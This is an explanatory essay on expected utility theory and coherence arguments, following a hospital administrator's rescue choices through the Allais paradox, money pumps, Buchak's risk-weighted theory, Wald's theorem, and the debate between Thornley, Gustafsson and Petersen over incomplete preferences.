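In the evening, plan A has a 50% chance of saving 100 people and plan B has a 45% chance of saving 500. Robert prefers plan B, so he changes the orders and one patient dies. By morning the storm has missed the road. Plan A would now save 100 people for certain, and plan B has a 90% chance of saving 500. Robert prefers plan A, so he changes the orders back and a second patient dies.

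The team saves 100 people, as it would have if Robert had never changed the orders, but two patients have died. If the road had closed, one patient would have died without any benefit to anyone else. Leaving the orders alone would have been better either way, so Robert's strategy was dominated. In Yudkowsky's version, the agent pays a penny to move a switch and another penny to move it back.

Yudkowsky considers two defences of the preference for certainty. The first is that certainty helps people plan. He agrees, but points out that this benefit should grow smoothly as the odds improve instead of jumping at 100%, and that his example leaves no time to plan. The second is that certainty feels good. He accepts that such feelings have value, but doubts that a moment of comfort is worth much when lives are at stake. In Robert's case, the comfort is also his own, while the harm falls on other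 people.

### What the argument assumes

Robert loses the second patient because he decides again in the morning, as if the storm had never threatened the road. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, derived independence from general conditions on how agents act in a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events in the order they occur. A plain-language summary from 2026, also called *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, sets out the conditions. These two do most of the work:

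- If two trees make the same consequences available, the agent should end up with the same consequences in both, whatever order the choices come in.
- At any point in a tree, the agent should choose as it would if the part still ahead were the whole problem.

In the morning, the second condition requires Robert to ignore the storm and choose as if someone had just offered him either saving 100 lives for certain or a 90% chance of saving 500. He would save the 100. The first condition requires him to choose the same plan in the evening as in the morning, since the same consequences are available. He should therefore choose plan A in the evening too, but he prefers plan B.

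Hammond also requires the agent to have a policy for every finite decision tree, which lets him build whatever tree the proof needs. If we also assume that small changes in the odds never cause sudden changes in which choices are acceptable, the agent must maximise expected utility. Anything that ought to affect a decision, including regret, must count as a consequence.

### Planning around your own preferences

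A sophisticated chooser predicts what they will want later and plans around it, as the foresighted pizza diner did. In the evening, a sophisticated Robert realises that if he changed the orders to plan B, he would change them back in the morning, so he leaves them at plan A. He gives up the plan he preferred, but no lives are wasted.

*Money-Pump Arguments*, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, describes a trap that this agent also falls into. In a version with Robert, the orders start at plan B, and he can switch them to plan A in the morning for free. The evening before, he can seal the orders to prevent the switch, but then one patient will die. He knows that he will switch to plan A if he doesn't seal them, and he prefers plan B with one patient dead to plan A, so he seals them. Like the pizza diner, he foresees his later choice and still ends up worse off than he had to be, since leaving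 the orders alone would have given him plan B without the death.

### Sticking to the plan

A resolute chooser picks the best overall plan at the start and then carries it out. Edward McClennen developed this approach in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). If Robert is resolute and his orders start at plan B, he leaves them there in the morning, even though he would take the 100 certain lives if he were choosing afresh. He doesn't need a seal, and he keeps his Allais preferences without any avoidable loss.

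*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay from March 2026, makes this central to its case against expected utility theory. It argues that obeying independence is enough to protect an agent from certain losses but isn't necessary, since a resolute agent is protected too. The essay at first claimed the same for sophisticated choosers. After the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected, its author added a note accepting that sophisticated choosers can end up paying for something they could have kept for free.

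The essay also defends the Allais pattern itself, arguing that it makes sense for people with a bigger safety net to take bigger risks. A commenter pointed out that this gets the pattern backwards. In Allais's original gambles, both options in the first pair include the same 89% chance of $1 million, and both options in the second pair include the same 89% chance of nothing. People choose the safer option in the first pair, where their safety net is bigger.

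The essay also draws part of its case from ergodicity economics, an approach associated with the physicist Ole Peters that ranks gambles by how fast they make wealth grow over time. Under this approach, an investor whose gains and losses compound should be cautious. Commenters disagreed about whether it violates independence. Either way, it gives Robert little support, because it ranks gambles by their averages when gains add up instead of compounding. Lives saved in separate rescues add up, so it would favour the 90% chance of saving 500.

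One standard defence of the Allais pattern keeps the independence axiom. In the first choice, saving nobody would mean having thrown away a certain rescue, which might be worse than saving nobody after an attempt that was unlikely to work. If so, the outcomes differ and the pattern doesn't violate the axiom. The essay's author objects that this move can excuse any choice, as the twitching creature showed. A reader suggested testing the explanation by having people choose for a charity without learning the result, so they couldn't be disappointed. Thornley didn't know of any such study. The explanation is weaker for lives than for money, because people who die lose just as much even if their chance of rescue was poor.

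Gustafsson responds to resolute choice by asking what Robert prefers in the morning. If Robert still prefers, all things considered, to save 100 people for certain, then following the plan goes against his preference. If adopting the plan changed his preference, he has avoided the loss by giving up the preferences he was trying to defend. He might instead value sticking to plans for its own sake, but Gustafsson considers this irrational because any reasons Robert had for the plan in the evening no longer apply.

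The March essay answers that a resolute agent's preferences are about the whole plan, so they never change and the agent never chooses against them. This is consistent but has an odd result. Suppose that on two mornings Robert has the same 500 patients, the same plans and the same odds. He saves 100 people for certain on the morning when no storm was ever forecast, but risks saving nobody on the morning when a storm could have closed the road and didn't. The patients could fairly ask why the storm matters. An expected utility maximiser never has this problem, because its plans already agree with its later choices (Sarin and Wakker 1998).

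The switch argument therefore shows only that people who violate independence must either accept losing lives for nothing in some situations or let events that never happened affect which risks they take with people's lives.

### Giving risk its own weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak has the most developed alternative theory of how people should choose. Briggs (2015), in *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's 2013 book of that name, explains that the theory adds a third ingredient to probability and utility. This is a function r that measures how much weight an agent gives to a chance of doing better. For a gamble with two possible results, the formula is:

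value = u(worse result) + r(p) × [u(better result) − u(worse result)]

Here p is the probability of the better result. With more than two results, the calculation starts with the utility of the worst and adds each improvement in utility, multiplied by the value of r for the probability of doing at least that well. This is ordinary expected utility if r(p) equals p, and the agent is averse to risk if r(p) is lower than p.

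Buchak's theory can represent the Allais pattern even if Robert values every life equally. Suppose his r shrinks any chance up to 90% to a fifth of its size and then climbs steeply to 1 at certainty:

| Option | r(p) | Value in lives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 for certain | 1 | 100 |
| 90% chance of 500 | 0.18 | 90 |
| 50% chance of 100 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 45% chance of 500 | 0.09 | 45 |

Robert now prefers plan A in the first choice and plan B in the second, but only because his attitude to risk is extreme. With a milder function such as r(p) = p², he would value a 90% chance of saving 500 at 405 lives and choose it easily.

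Buchak's agents can face the same traps as anyone else who violates independence. She recommends that they be either sophisticated or resolute. In reply to the charge that a sophisticated agent will sometimes pay for nothing, she argues that the better sequence of actions was never really available, because people can choose only one action at a time. Gustafsson answers this kind of defence by agreeing that paying may be the best choice at the time, but criticising the agent's preferences, which are the reason the better sequence is out of reach.

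Buchak also resists the Dutch book argument. A risk-seeking agent might accept poor odds on heads, and equally poor odds on tails, when each bet is offered alone. But the agent wouldn't necessarily accept both together, because in Buchak's theory the value of a bet depends on which other bets the agent holds. Briggs sees drawbacks on both sides, and suggests that the theory might supplement expected utility instead of replacing it.

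### One life, or a 1% chance of a thousand

In a harder case from *On expected utility* (Carlsmith, 2022), Robert can either save one person for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 1,000. If he values every life equally, he should take the gamble, because it saves ten lives in expectation. But it will almost certainly save nobody, and someone he could have saved will die.

The usual defence of such gambles is that they save more people in the long run. By the law of large numbers, the share of successes in many independent trials is very likely to be close to the probability of success. If Robert faced this choice 69 times and always gambled, he would have a slightly better than even chance of at least one success, which would save far more people than the 69 he could have saved for certain. After 500 gambles, the chance that he had saved nobody would be under 1%. Many hospital decisions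 are like this, because a hospital treats thousands of patients whose results are largely independent.

The defence fails if Robert will face the choice only once, or if the results aren't independent. If success depends on some fixed fact, such as whether certain digits of pi are odd, he could gamble a thousand times and lose every time. Carlsmith makes the same point about joint efforts. If there is a 5% chance that an asteroid is heading for Earth and many people work to deflect it, there is a 95% chance that all their work is unnecessary.

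A loss early on can also end the series. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an investor who puts everything into a startup with a 20% chance of paying back tenfold. The investment doubles the investor's money on average, but someone who tries to do this ten times in a row is almost certain to go bankrupt. An investor who instead received a new £100,000 to invest this way each year for ten years would have an 89% chance of doing at least as well as someone who kept the money in the bank.

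Carlsmith therefore gives arguments that apply to a single choice. One breaks the long shot into a series of ordinary gambles. Many people would give up saving one person for certain in exchange for a coin toss that saves five on heads. Many would also give up saving five for certain in exchange for a toss that saves fifteen. Someone who accepts both trades can make them one after the other, exchanging the certainty of saving one person for a one-in-four chance of saving fifteen.

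The chain can be longer. Suppose Robert is always indifferent between saving some number of people for certain and a 50% chance of saving twice as many. Linking seven of these choices makes him indifferent between saving one person for certain and a 1 in 128 chance of saving 128. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 is more likely to succeed and would save more people, so he should prefer it to saving one person for certain.

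This assumes that Robert's attitude to a coin toss doesn't change when another toss comes before it. Buchak and defenders of resolute choice deny this. Carlsmith supports the assumption with a version of the switch argument, so the chain adds little against someone who has already rejected that argument. The chain is more useful to someone who finds the 1% gamble reckless but doesn't object to any of the tosses.

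He next supposes that the gamble depends on drawing a ball from an urn of 100, and that ball 1 saves all 1,000 people. It shouldn't matter whether one of them, Bob, is saved on ball 1 or ball 2, since the two are equally likely. The same is true of moving Sally from ball 1 to ball 3. If we keep moving people, eventually each ball saves ten. That plan is certain to save ten people, which is better than saving one. If none of the moves made any difference, the original gamble was also better than saving one.

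Someone averse to risk will object that the moves do make a difference. Moving Bob raises the chance of saving at least one person from 1% to 2%, so they may see each move as an improvement. In Buchak's theory with r(p) = p², the original gamble is worth a tenth of a life and the final plan is worth ten lives. Carlsmith could answer that the moves improve Robert's chance of having saved somebody but don't help Bob, Sally or anyone else on the list, because everyone still has a 1% chance of survival.

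Carlsmith also asks what the people in danger would want, which is similar to one answer to Taurek. Suppose 1,000 people are drowning, and the safe option saves one of them at random. Each person has a 0.1% chance of surviving if Robert takes the safe option and a 1% chance if he gambles, so they all want him to gamble.

The same test settles Robert's Allais choices if 500 people are in danger and the 100 whom plan A could save are picked at random. In the first choice, each person has a 20% chance of survival under plan A and a 90% chance under plan B. In the second, the chances are 10% and 45%. Everyone therefore wants plan B both times. Consistency alone required Robert only to choose the same plan twice, but this shared preference gives him a reason to choose plan B.

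As with Johnny, the argument is weaker when Robert already knows whom the safe option would save. Carlsmith doubts that this knowledge should matter. If it did, all 1,000 people would have reason to pay in advance to stop Robert from finding out.

### Extremely small chances

If Robert keeps doubling, then after 33 coin tosses he is indifferent between saving one person for certain and a 1 in 8.6 billion chance of saving 8.6 billion people, more than everyone alive. If he also counts future people, he can continue indefinitely, and for any probability, however small, some prize will be large enough for him to let the person in front of him die. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Carlsmith regards it as a warning sign for expected utility theory, though he still thinks a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people is worth taking.

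In some extreme cases, the probability is also hard to estimate. If a stranger promises to save billions of people in return for Robert's wallet, Robert can do little more than guess how likely the stranger is to be honest. Better estimates would help him there, but not with a draw from an enormous urn, where the odds are already known.

Fanaticism follows from combining expected utility with a utility function that has no upper limit. Robert could avoid it by adopting a utility function with an upper limit. Suppose he gives saving n people a utility of n / (n + 10,000), which rises with n but never reaches 1. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 people is still worth about nine times as much as saving one person for certain. But a chance smaller than about 1 in 10,000 can never outweigh saving one person for certain, however many people it might save.

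With this function, though, saving a second million people is worth only about as much as saving the first 50. Robert would also have to give up the argument about Bob and the urn, because saving Bob would now be worth more if the ball drawn saves nobody else than if it also saves 999 others. With a much higher limit, these results would appear only at larger numbers, but gambles on smaller chances would also be justified. Carlsmith's best guess is that some such limit is the answer, though he hasn't worked out the details and doesn't expect to like them.

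## What the coherence theorems prove and what they assume

The budget proof covered choices whose results are known, and the arguments for weighting by probability went case by case. Defenders of expected utility usually appeal to the coherence theorems to connect every departure from the theory with a loss. The two most famous of these theorems derive expected utility from axioms about preference, and neither involves losses.

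### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered an agent who compares gambles with known odds. They showed that some utility function represents the agent's preferences, in the sense that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, if and only if the preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness. Of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
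- Transitivity. If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence. A preference between two gambles survives when we mix each, at the same odds, with the same third gamble.
- Continuity. If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.

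Continuity is the only axiom not yet discussed. A person violates it if they would never accept any risk of a patient's death, however small, to cure a headache.

A small example shows how the axioms together lead to expected utility. Suppose a rescue can save nobody, 100 people or 500 people. Completeness means Robert can compare saving 100 for certain with any chance of saving 500. Continuity means he is indifferent between the two at some chance, say 30%. Now give him a gamble with a 50% chance of saving 100 and a 20% chance of saving 500. Independence lets us replace saving 100 with a 30% chance of saving 500, since he likes them equally. He therefore values the gamble as much as a 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 35% chance of saving 500. We can reduce every other gamble to a single chance of saving 500 in the same way, and transitivity ensures that he prefers whichever gamble reduces to the higher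 chance. If saving nobody has a utility of 0, saving 100 a utility of 0.3 and saving 500 a utility of 1, each gamble's equivalent chance of saving 500 is its expected utility.

### Savage's theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the odds as given, but in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived them from the agent's preferences. In his framework, an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. If Robert would rather bet on one strain of a virus arriving than on another, for the same prize, he is treating the first strain as more likely. Savage showed that an agent whose preferences between acts satisfy his axioms chooses as if it had a utility function and a set of probabilities and used them to maximise expected utility.

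The axioms again include completeness, transitivity and a counterpart of independence. Savage also had to assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Otherwise Robert might prefer the first bet because he would have more use for the prize if that strain arrived.

### From axioms to losses

An administrator who violates one of these axioms doesn't maximise expected utility, but it doesn't follow from either theorem that anybody dies as a result. That takes a separate argument for each axiom, usually a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* defends the four axioms in order, and most of the arguments rely on axioms defended earlier:

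| Axiom | Other axioms the argument relies on |
|---|---|
| Completeness | none |
| Transitivity | completeness |
| Independence | completeness, transitivity |
| Continuity | completeness, transitivity, independence |

For continuity, Gustafsson finds only something that is almost a money pump.

Transitivity shows why the order matters. The pizza diner's circular preferences violate it, but so do some preferences that contain no circle. In one of Gustafsson's examples, a coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and is indifferent within each pair. But the drinker can tell one lump from three, and prefers three.

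Suppose this drinker has a cup with three lumps. A trader swaps it for a two-lump cup plus a penny, swaps that for a one-lump cup plus another penny, and finally sells back the three-lump cup for five pennies. The drinker ends up with the original cup and three pennies less. (A drinker who saw all the offers coming could refuse the first, so Gustafsson uses other sequences against agents who plan ahead.) The drinker is indifferent between the cups in each of the first two swaps, so any bonus, however small, is enough to make the drinker accept. If the drinker couldn't compare the cups, a penny might make no difference. The argument for transitivity therefore has to assume completeness.

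### Two strains of a virus

The statistician Abraham Wald does connect probabilities with avoidable losses in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947). He compared ways of deciding by the harm each one risks in every possible state of the world. He proved that, under weak conditions, any way of deciding can be matched or beaten in every state by one that minimises expected harm for some assignment of probabilities to those states.

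Suppose Robert has to buy one of three vaccine stockpiles before he knows which of two strains of a virus will arrive:

| Stockpile | Lives saved if strain 1 arrives | Lives saved if strain 2 arrives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 100 |
| C | 40 | 40 |
| Even mixture of A and B | 50 | 50 |

The last row gives expected lives saved. Neither A nor B dominates C, since each saves nobody if the wrong strain arrives. But the even mixture saves ten more people than C in expectation whichever strain arrives, so it dominates C.

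No probability would make C the best choice, either. If strain 1 has probability p, A saves 100p people in expectation, B saves 100(1 − p), and C saves 40. One of the two strains must have a probability of at least a half, so either A or B saves at least 50.

If C saved 60 people under either strain, no mixture would dominate it, and some probabilities would make it the best choice. Robert should buy it whenever p is between 0.4 and 0.6, because then neither 100p nor 100(1 − p) exceeds 60.

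Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, gives a simple form of the theorem: when there are finitely many possible states, a decision rule is undominated if and only if it is the best rule for some set of probabilities that are all above zero. This is correct for a finite list of options and their mixtures. If the edge of the achievable region is curved, some undominated choices may be best only if some state has probability zero, just as the plan that saved only children needed a weight of zero on old people.

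A decision rule can also be a plan that depends on evidence. Suppose a laboratory test identifies the strain correctly 80% of the time. Buying whichever stockpile matches the test result saves 80 people in expectation under either strain, so it dominates the even mixture. Rougier also proves that one can find the best plan for a given set of probabilities by taking each test result separately, updating the probabilities with Bayes's theorem, and choosing the best action. If the strains were equally likely initially, a result for strain 1 raises its probability to 80%, and A then saves 80 people in expectation compared with 20 for B. Someone who follows an undominated plan therefore acts as if they used Bayes's theorem to learn from evidence.

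### Probabilities as prices

This is the same result as the one about budgets, with the two strains replacing children and old people. The slope of the supporting line gives the odds of the strains instead of an exchange rate between age groups, and the two weights become probabilities when scaled to add up to 1.

A hospital can waste lives by acting on inconsistent odds, just as it can by acting on inconsistent prices. Suppose its vaccine team changes an order in a way that saves 10 more people if strain 1 arrives but 30 fewer if strain 2 does. The team that buys antiviral drugs changes its order too, saving 15 more people if strain 2 arrives but 10 fewer if strain 1 does. The first change makes sense only if strain 1 is at least three times as likely as strain 2, and the second only if it is at most one and a half times as likely. Together, the changes save no additional people if strain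 1 arrives and 15 fewer if strain 2 does.

Abram Demski, in *Complete Class* (2018), points out that the mathematics doesn't require the columns to be states. If each column is a person and each number is how well an option turns out for that person, the theorem applies to groups. Any choice that couldn't be improved for one member without harming another is the best choice under some weighting of the members' interests. This is close to an argument for utilitarianism by the economist John Harsanyi. But the weights needn't be equal, so a group that cares a hundred times as much about one member as about the rest also meets this condition.

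Similarly, Wald's theorem doesn't require the probabilities to be sensible. Robert could buy A when all the evidence points to strain 2, and his choice would still be undominated, because it is best for someone who expects strain 1.

### What the mixture assumes about risk

The claim that C is dominated depends on what "an even mixture" means. If Robert can buy half of A and half of B, and each half saves half as many people, he saves 50 people whichever strain arrives. C is then worse in every respect, and his attitude to risk doesn't matter.

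If he can't divide the stockpiles, he has to toss a coin to choose which to buy. Half the time he will save nobody, while C is certain to save 40. Anyone who calls the toss better is already assuming a view about risk, as with the indivisible plans for children and old people.

Suppose Robert's utility is the square root of the number saved. C then has a utility of about 6.3. The toss has an expected utility of 5, as do A and B if the strains are equally likely, so C is the best choice. This doesn't contradict Wald, because his theorem applies to utilities and the table listed lives. But the theorem needs those utilities to start with. Demski gets them by applying the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem separately within each state, so the argument depends on that theorem's axioms again. Robert would also prefer C under Buchak's theory with r(p) = p², since he would value the toss at only 25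 lives under either strain.

Demski sketches how to avoid the independence axiom by treating how the coin lands as part of the state of the world. This gives four states, one for each combination of strain and coin result. In two of them the toss saves nobody and C saves 40 people, so in terms of lives the toss no longer dominates C. Wald's theorem is therefore a good argument for having consistent probabilities, but it doesn't by itself determine how much risk to take.

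Rougier also warns that only some of the choices that fit a probability improve on a given choice that doesn't. C is dominated when mixing is allowed, and A isn't, but A doesn't dominate C. If Robert switches from C to A because no probability fits C, he will save nobody if strain 2 arrives, when he could have saved 40. Rougier notes that statisticians sometimes keep using a dominated rule because nobody has found a rule that dominates it.

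### Thornley's objection

Elliott Thornley argued in 2023, in *There are no coherence theorems*, that the usual appeal to these results is a mistake. He was looking for a theorem which states that agents who can't be represented as maximising expected utility are liable to choose dominated strategies. He went through the results that people cite and found that none of them states this:

| Theorem | What follows from it | Why it falls short |
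|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Agents who satisfy the axioms maximise expected utility | It does not concern dominated strategies |
| Savage | The same, with probabilities derived from preferences | It does not concern dominated strategies |
| Dutch book theorems | Agents whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability can be made to lose | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
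| Wald | Undominated choices are best for some probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

Money-pump arguments concern dominated strategies, but they aren't theorems. They depend on assumptions about how a rational agent behaves in a series of choices, and Thornley thinks one of these assumptions is probably false.

His main target is completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences can't be represented as maximising expected utility, because a utility function gives every option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is higher. Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms also assume completeness, so they fail without it.

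Doubts about completeness are much older than Thornley's essay. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the theory's axioms. Aumann thought the other axioms also describe people badly, but that completeness is hard to accept even as an ideal.

### Ten children or twenty old people

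Suppose Robert can save ten children, nine children or twenty old people. He prefers saving ten children to saving nine. But he can't say whether either group of children is worth more or less than the twenty old people.

He isn't indifferent between the ten children and the twenty old people, because if he were, he would prefer the old people to nine children. Thornley calls the relation a preferential gap, and a small improvement to either option doesn't turn it into a preference. In his example, an extra dollar settles the choice between two pots of ten dollars, which is a case of indifference, but might not settle the choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album.

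Robert has to choose something, but his choice may be arbitrary, so it doesn't necessarily show what he prefers. Economists who define preference by observed choice usually assume that it does. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) explains that their framework excludes options that can't be compared, because it assumes completeness. To tell a gap in his preferences from indifference, we would have to vary the options slightly and see whether his choice changes reliably.

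Robert may have a gap in his preferences because his values settle the exchange rate between children and old people only roughly. Suppose he is sure that a child counts for at least one and a half old people and at most five, but his beliefs don't narrow the range further. He prefers one plan to another only if it comes out ahead at every rate in that range. Saving sixty old people comes out ahead of saving ten children at every rate, so he prefers it. Saving twenty old people comes out ahead at some rates and behind at others, so he prefers neither plan. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* derives a general version of this model, with a family of utility functions instead of a single one.

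A gap in Robert's preferences could lead him to waste a life. His current plan will save the ten children. Someone offers to exchange it for a plan that saves the twenty old people, and then to exchange that for a plan that saves nine children. He has no preference against either exchange, so he might accept both, and one more child would then die without anyone else being saved in return.

Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, once Robert has given up the ten children for the old people, he can't accept the nine. Refusing them doesn't go against his preferences, because he never preferred the nine children to the old people.

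Thornley proves that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it foresees its options and later choices. Suppose Robert gives up A and must then choose between B and C, where B is worse than A. The rule forbids B, so he must take C. That would go against his preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, since his strict preferences are transitive, C would also be worse than A, and with foresight he would never have given up A for a choice between two worse options.

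The rule relies on foresight. Robert might pass up the chance to save ten children in order to save twenty old people, then unexpectedly learn that he can now save only nine children or five old people. Both options are worse than saving the ten children, so the rule forbids both and doesn't help him choose between them. Thornley would blame such a loss on Robert's lack of information rather than his preferences.

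### Objections from Yudkowsky, Habryka and Wentworth

Yudkowsky replied in a comment that he could supply the missing theorem himself. Wald's theorem requires complete and transitive preferences, and he argued that a money pump rules out circular ones. If an agent had no preference between two options, he said, he would swap them in whichever direction helped him pump money, and the agent shouldn't object. Thornley answered that an agent following his rule can object. He added that the money pump against circular preferences doesn't establish transitivity, as the coffee drinker shows.

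Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete agent that is incoherent but not dominated, and suggested that Thornley's agents might avoid domination only in the way a rock does, by having no preferences to frustrate. Thornley replied that a rock is a bad comparison, since we can describe it as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. Robert with his three plans is a better example. He clearly wants to save more children, he would accept any plan that saved more children and more old people, and if he follows Thornley's rule, he never ends up saving nine children when he could have saved ten.

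Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, objected to the title and to the definition behind it. He argued that the theorems are real and concern agents who act coherently. He also thought most of the writers Thornley criticised had claimed only that an incoherent agent would do worse in some situations, which might never arise. Thornley replied that he denied even this weaker claim, because an agent that has gaps in its preferences but follows his rule avoids the loss in every such situation it can foresee. Other people can use the phrase "coherence theorem" more loosely, but they then have to show that the theorems they mean support their conclusion.

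Habryka seems right that Thornley's title overstates the point, since Wald's theorem has real consequences for any agent whose values are complete. But Thornley argues more convincingly that one cannot prove that every agent who fails to maximise expected utility risks a dominated choice.

John Wentworth, an AI researcher, defends the theorems differently. In a review of Yudkowsky's essay, he calls it a mistake to treat the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as the main coherence theorem, or perhaps as one at all. He relies instead on results like Wald's, which allow probabilities to be derived rather than assumed. He concedes that these results have gaps. An idealised financial market, for example, wastes no resources but can't in general be described as a single agent maximising expected utility. Wentworth suspects that the right theorem has yet to be found, and he takes the variety of results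 suggesting similar conclusions as evidence that it exists.

Thornley answers the appeal to Wald by arguing that the proof fails without completeness. If Robert can't give each result a single number, there is no point on the graph to represent his choice, and so no line through it whose slope could be interpreted as a probability.

Wentworth once thought that incomplete preferences were harmless, but in *Why Not Subagents?* he and David Lorell argue that an agent with such preferences can do better, even by its original preferences, if it commits in advance to a more complete set. Suppose Robert's current plan saves nine children, and he could exchange it for one that saves the twenty old people, then exchange that for one that saves ten children. If he accepts only offers that he prefers to what he has, he will refuse the first exchange and never reach the second. If he commits in advance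 to accepting the first, he can make both exchanges and save one more child.

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley agrees that an administrator who judges one trade at a time in this way can end up with a dominated result, but he points out that there are other ways to choose with incomplete preferences. If Robert knows that both offers are coming, he can accept both, because he has no preference against saving the old people. He can plan ahead like this without deciding how many old people a child is worth.

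### Paying to avoid a future choice

Gustafsson accepts that the simple exchange doesn't force anyone into a loss, and gives a more elaborate pump that is meant to. In terms of Robert's patients, it looks like this:

1. Save nine children and finish, or wait.
2. Save eight children and finish, or wait.
3. Save twenty old people and finish, or wait.
4. Save ten children, or save nineteen old people.

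Robert knows all four steps in advance and reasons backwards. At the last step, he has no preference between ten children and nineteen old people, so he might choose either. Waiting at the third step could therefore leave him with nineteen old people instead of twenty, and it can't lead to anything he prefers to twenty. To be safe, he plans to take the twenty. At the second step, he has no preference between eight children and twenty old people, so he might take the eight. Waiting at the first step could therefore leave him with eight children instead of nine, and he expects no result that he prefers to nine. He again takes the safe option and saves nine children, when he could have waited and saved ten.

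With Thornley's rule, Robert can wait without risk. If he turns down the twenty old people at the third step, he won't choose nineteen at the fourth, so he will save the ten children.

Gustafsson answers that the rule makes Robert honour a sunk cost. By the last step, Robert can no longer save twenty old people and must choose between saving ten children and saving nineteen old people. Since he has no preference between them, choosing the nineteen isn't irrational. Gustafsson also argues that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent later does. If waiting would be a mistake when it leads to saving nineteen old people, it is also a mistake when it doesn't. He grants that the pump would fail if people were rationally required to stick to a plan whenever they have no preference for leaving it, but he sees no basis for such a requirement.

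However, Robert only has to follow the rule and know that he will; it doesn't have to be a requirement of reason. If he is certain that he will save the ten children at the last step, giving up a child's life at the first step to protect himself from his later choice looks like a worse mistake than honouring a sunk cost. Gustafsson considers an agent who is certain about a future choice in this way and holds that caution is still required, which is hard to accept when a child dies because of that caution.

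Agents who follow Thornley's rule avoid dominated results, but some of their choices can still look unreasonable. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, but can't compare A with C. Offered A or C, they might take C. Now suppose that choosing C also lets them trade C for B and then B for A, at a penny per trade. They foresee that if they chose C they would end up with A and be two pennies poorer, so they would pay a penny to get A straight away. The extra options that come with C have made them willing to pay to avoid it. When a commenter raised this case, Thornley was inclined to call the behaviour irrational, but he pointed out that it isn't dominated, because the person never settles for something worse than another available option.

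### Whether a price appears anyway

Thornley's rule depends on what an agent has already turned down, so each choice restricts the later ones. The hospital's cardiac and respiratory wards, which give up four and two old people respectively for each child they save, show how far this can go:

| Cardiac ward treats | Respiratory ward treats | Children saved | Old people saved | Old people per child that would fit |
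|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old people | Old people | 0 | 12 | 2 or fewer |
| Old people | Children | 2 | 8 | 2 to 4 |
| Children | Children | 4 | 0 | 4 or more |
| Children | Old people | 2 | 4 | none |

Robert's rough range of 1.5 to 5 includes both 2 and 4, so he has no preference in either ward taken alone. If he picked arbitrarily in each, he might end up with the last plan and let four old people die for nothing. To avoid this, he has to coordinate the wards. Once he has told the cardiac ward to treat children, he must tell the respiratory ward to do the same, even though he has no preference between its two options.

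Suppose he does this and faces the same choices the next year. If he then has both wards treat old people, he will have saved four children and twelve old people over the two years. Choosing the second plan both times would have saved four children and sixteen old people. After the first year's choice, he can avoid such a loss only by repeating that choice or choosing the second plan, and both fit a rate of four old people per child. Robert began with a range from one and a half to five old people per child, but an observer who assumed that he never wastes a life would now put the rate between four and five.

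The theorem about budgets doesn't assume that Robert has complete preferences. If his options are divisible, or small and numerous, every undominated plan fits some exchange rate, whether or not he had one in mind. An administrator with gaps in his values can therefore still be wasteful when his spending fits no exchange rate, and the gaps don't excuse it.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen examines how far such narrowing goes. He refines Thornley's rule so that the agent compares whole plans, including what to do after each chance event, and never follows a plan that is worse than another it could have followed. He proves that the refined rule protects agents with incomplete preferences from dominated plans under uncertainty as well. He then asks whether such agents will eventually act as if their preferences were complete, a worry he calls trammelling.

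Petersen argues that the answer is no if the agent knows all its possible choices in advance. It picks one of several acceptable plans and carries it out. Its later choices may seem to express an exchange rate between the things it values, but it could equally well have picked another plan. He likens the agent to a mule that can't compare hay with water and sets off arbitrarily towards the hay. Once the mule is walking, we can predict where it will end up, but we haven't discovered that it prefers hay.

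For choices the agent didn't foresee, Petersen proves that the narrowing has a limit. If options fall into classes, with everything inside a class comparable and nothing comparable across classes, the agent will always remain free to choose between the best members of each class. Robert's options don't fall into such classes, because he can compare twenty old people with sixty, and sixty old people with ten children, but not twenty old people with ten children. Petersen's limit therefore doesn't apply to an administrator whose values determine only a rough exchange rate.

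Wentworth objected that Petersen had moved the problem instead of solving it. An agent that picks a plan at the start and then follows it behaves from then on as if its preferences were complete, and for many purposes its behaviour is what matters. Petersen maintains that the range of plans acceptable at the start also matters.

They are partly answering different questions. If Robert has wasted nothing, someone auditing the hospital's finished budget will find a price in it, so it matters little to the auditor whether Robert's preferences are complete. Someone trying to predict the budget beforehand can't rely on a price, because Robert could settle on any rate in his range, and a slightly better offer might not change his mind. When his options are few and indivisible, even the auditor may not find a price.

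## Why agents with limited time and computation should care about coherence

An auditor can feasibly look for a price in Robert's finished budget, but it would be much harder for Robert to be coherent about everything. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a robot with opinions on only 50 independent yes-or-no questions. The answers can combine in 2⁵⁰ ways, over a quadrillion, and the robot would need a probability and a utility for each combination. It would also have to revise these numbers whenever it learned something.

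Coherence also requires people to believe everything that follows from what they are already sure of. Anyone who can multiply knows enough to find the two prime factors of 82,717, but few people could do it in ten seconds.

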